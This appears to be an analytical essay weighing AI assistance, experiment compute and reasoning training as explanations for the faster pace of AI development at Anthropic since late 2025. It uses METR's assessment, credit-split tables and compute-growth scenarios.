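Labour includes the work of both people and AI. If AI doubles it and nothing else changes, software progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. But the company now has twice as many ideas ready to test and no more chips to test them on, so each additional chip is worth more. The exponents add to 1, so the value of one more chip depends only on the ratio of labour to compute. If chips cost the same as before, the company does best to double its R&D compute too, which restores the old ratio.

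| | Labour | R&D compute | Software progress | AI's share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra compute | 2× | 1× | 1.46× | 100% |
| Just under a third of the best adjustment | 2× | 1.24× | 1.61× | 80% |
| Full adjustment | 2× | 2× | 2× | 55% |

With full adjustment, 55 percent of the credit goes to AI and 45 percent to compute. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the speed-up to AI and 36 percent to R&D compute, leaving 20 percent for everything else. Tadepalli points out that this doesn't contradict METR's finding about compute, which concerns training runs, not experiments.

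The weak point is the price of chips. A company that wants more compute for experiments has to buy scarce chips or divert them from training and customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that AI's share would reach 80 percent only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. It also reports Tadepalli's argument that if labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes, the share would stay below 75 percent even with a fourfold rise. One Anthropic researcher told METR that ideas and compute still held them back, but code no longer did.

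Tadepalli shows what a sensible company would do, but not what Anthropic did. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grew about fourfold a year, but growth at a steady rate cannot by itself explain a change of pace. For compute to explain the change, R&D compute would have to have grown faster after October 2025 than before. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute. Figures for 2024 to 2026 would do much to settle whether R&D compute grew faster.

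The disagreement may also be partly about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI the company would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra experiments, and METR could reasonably credit both to AI. Without the extra chips, the company would have lost only the 45 percent. Each share measures the loss from removing a different factor, like the shares for compute and methods in the Shapley example, and the two add up to more than 100 percent.

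Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" that depends partly on what is causing progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. The second condition is harder to meet if additional R&D compute counts as a separate input. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

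In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR applied a different test to earlier models. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's view that the public version of Anthropic's August report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

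### A late copy of OpenAI's speed-up?

nostalgebraist has a simpler explanation for the change at Anthropic. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, and after each break the scores rose in a nearly straight line. The record across the industry did not double twice, as it would have if Anthropic had added a new source of speed on top of OpenAI's. Anthropic caught up and then set the record itself. The change is visible in Epoch's public index too, without any unreleased models. On this view, Anthropic's speed-up is the gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later.

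This weakens METR's argument that a one-time cause is unlikely to keep progress fast for a whole year. The industry's faster pace has lasted since September 2024, when AI could hardly have been speeding up research. A change in training methods can evidently sustain faster progress for a long time, perhaps because it makes many further improvements possible.

On the other hand, two similar bends in noisy data don't prove a common cause. METR saw internal figures on RL and pretraining, which would presumably have shown a late start in reasoning training, and most of its staff still favoured AI assistance as the explanation. METR also accepts that other causes mattered in late 2025. Both explanations could be right if reasoning training started the speed-up and AI assistance accounted for a growing share of it in 2026. That would fit the public evidence best, though the redactions make it impossible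 to tell when AI assistance became the main cause.

OpenAI is a natural comparison because its researchers also have strong coding agents. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) cites charts that OpenAI published in November as evidence against METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of AI tools and tokens had risen by about 900 percent since July, and the amount of code per contributor had risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. If AI assistance alone doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, something similar should have happened at OpenAI, whose models are nearly as good.

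The flat number of experiments is evidence against a large speed-up only if the experiments stayed the same size and quality. OpenAI's researchers may be running bigger experiments or using AI to choose better ones. But the charts fit Tadepalli's view that compute limits research once code becomes easy to produce.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam doubts that benchmarks show the real pace of progress. He compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with OpenAI's data on its own research work. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that the models complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than the extrapolations imply. Data from Google also show that real work is messier than the tests. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures. His criticism therefore doesn't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic,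 which METR limits to well-specified tasks. But it is a good reason not to extend that estimate to research as a whole.

The evidence best supports reasoning training as the cause of the change of pace in 2024, and a mixture of causes for the change at Anthropic since late 2025. AI assistance has probably become an important part of that mixture. The published arguments are consistent with its share being between a third and four fifths, but they rest on one company's partly hidden data. Faster growth in training compute is the least likely explanation in both cases.

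### If compute grew more slowly

Losing a factor could slow progress the most even if that factor didn't cause the speed-up. Training compute for the largest models has grown fivefold a year, but chip sales now grow only 2.5-fold a year. If training compute slowed to that rate, its logarithm would grow 57 percent as fast as before. The table shows how this would change the ECI's gain of 14 points a year under four sets of assumptions, and what would happen if compute stopped growing.

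| Assumption | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute brings half of the gain, and software progress is unaffected | 11 points | 7 points |
| Compute brings four fifths of the gain, and software progress is unaffected | 9 points | 3 points |
| Software progress slows in proportion to compute | 8 points | 0 points |
| Compute brings half of the gain, and AI doubles software progress | 18 points | 14 points |

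These are illustrations. The third row, the most pessimistic, would apply if better methods come mainly from experiments and each further improvement takes more of them. The last row assumes instead that AI can speed up research a great deal with the chips a company already has. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wide disagreement among experts on this. Some expect AI systems to make several years of progress in one year through software alone, while others expect a shortage of compute, or the growing difficulty of finding new algorithms, to stop the process.

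Published forecasts are divided in the same way. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once RL compute had finished catching up, but its median forecast for human-level AI was still only about three years away. Anthropic's results up to October show no such slowdown, though the forecast has another year to run. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration found by METR compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For the acceleration to compound, each improvement in AI must speed up research enough to bring the next one sooner, and a shortage of chips for experiments could prevent that.

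METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in training compute, experiment compute, data or algorithms that would stop further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding also assumes that Anthropic can keep buying compute, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if a government or a shortage prevented that. Tadepalli concludes that rules restricting R&D compute would be more effective than one would infer from METR's 80 percent figure.

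Losing compute would therefore probably slow progress more than losing either of the other two factors. It is the only one of the three that pretraining, RL, experiments and AI assistants all use, so withholding it would also reduce every other source of gains. The size of the effect is very uncertain, as the range in the table shows.

Training iterations are harder to withhold separately. A developer that halved the number of pretraining steps but doubled the batch size would lose almost nothing, as long as the batch stayed below the critical size. It would lose far more without the RL steps. Models without reasoning have improved more slowly, by 6 points a year, which gives a rough estimate of the progress that would remain without RL steps. That estimate is probably low because developers have neglected those models.

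The effect of generality would come mostly through money and would take longer to appear. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. A narrower product might have earned less and paid for fewer chips, but programming alone may have brought in much of Anthropic's revenue.

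AI may not need much breadth to assist with research either. The published evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI is mostly about writing code and running experiments. A model that could do only those things might speed up AI research nearly as much as one that can also draft contracts and plan holidays. It would still need the judgement to choose good experiments, and nobody has shown whether training on code and research alone would teach that.
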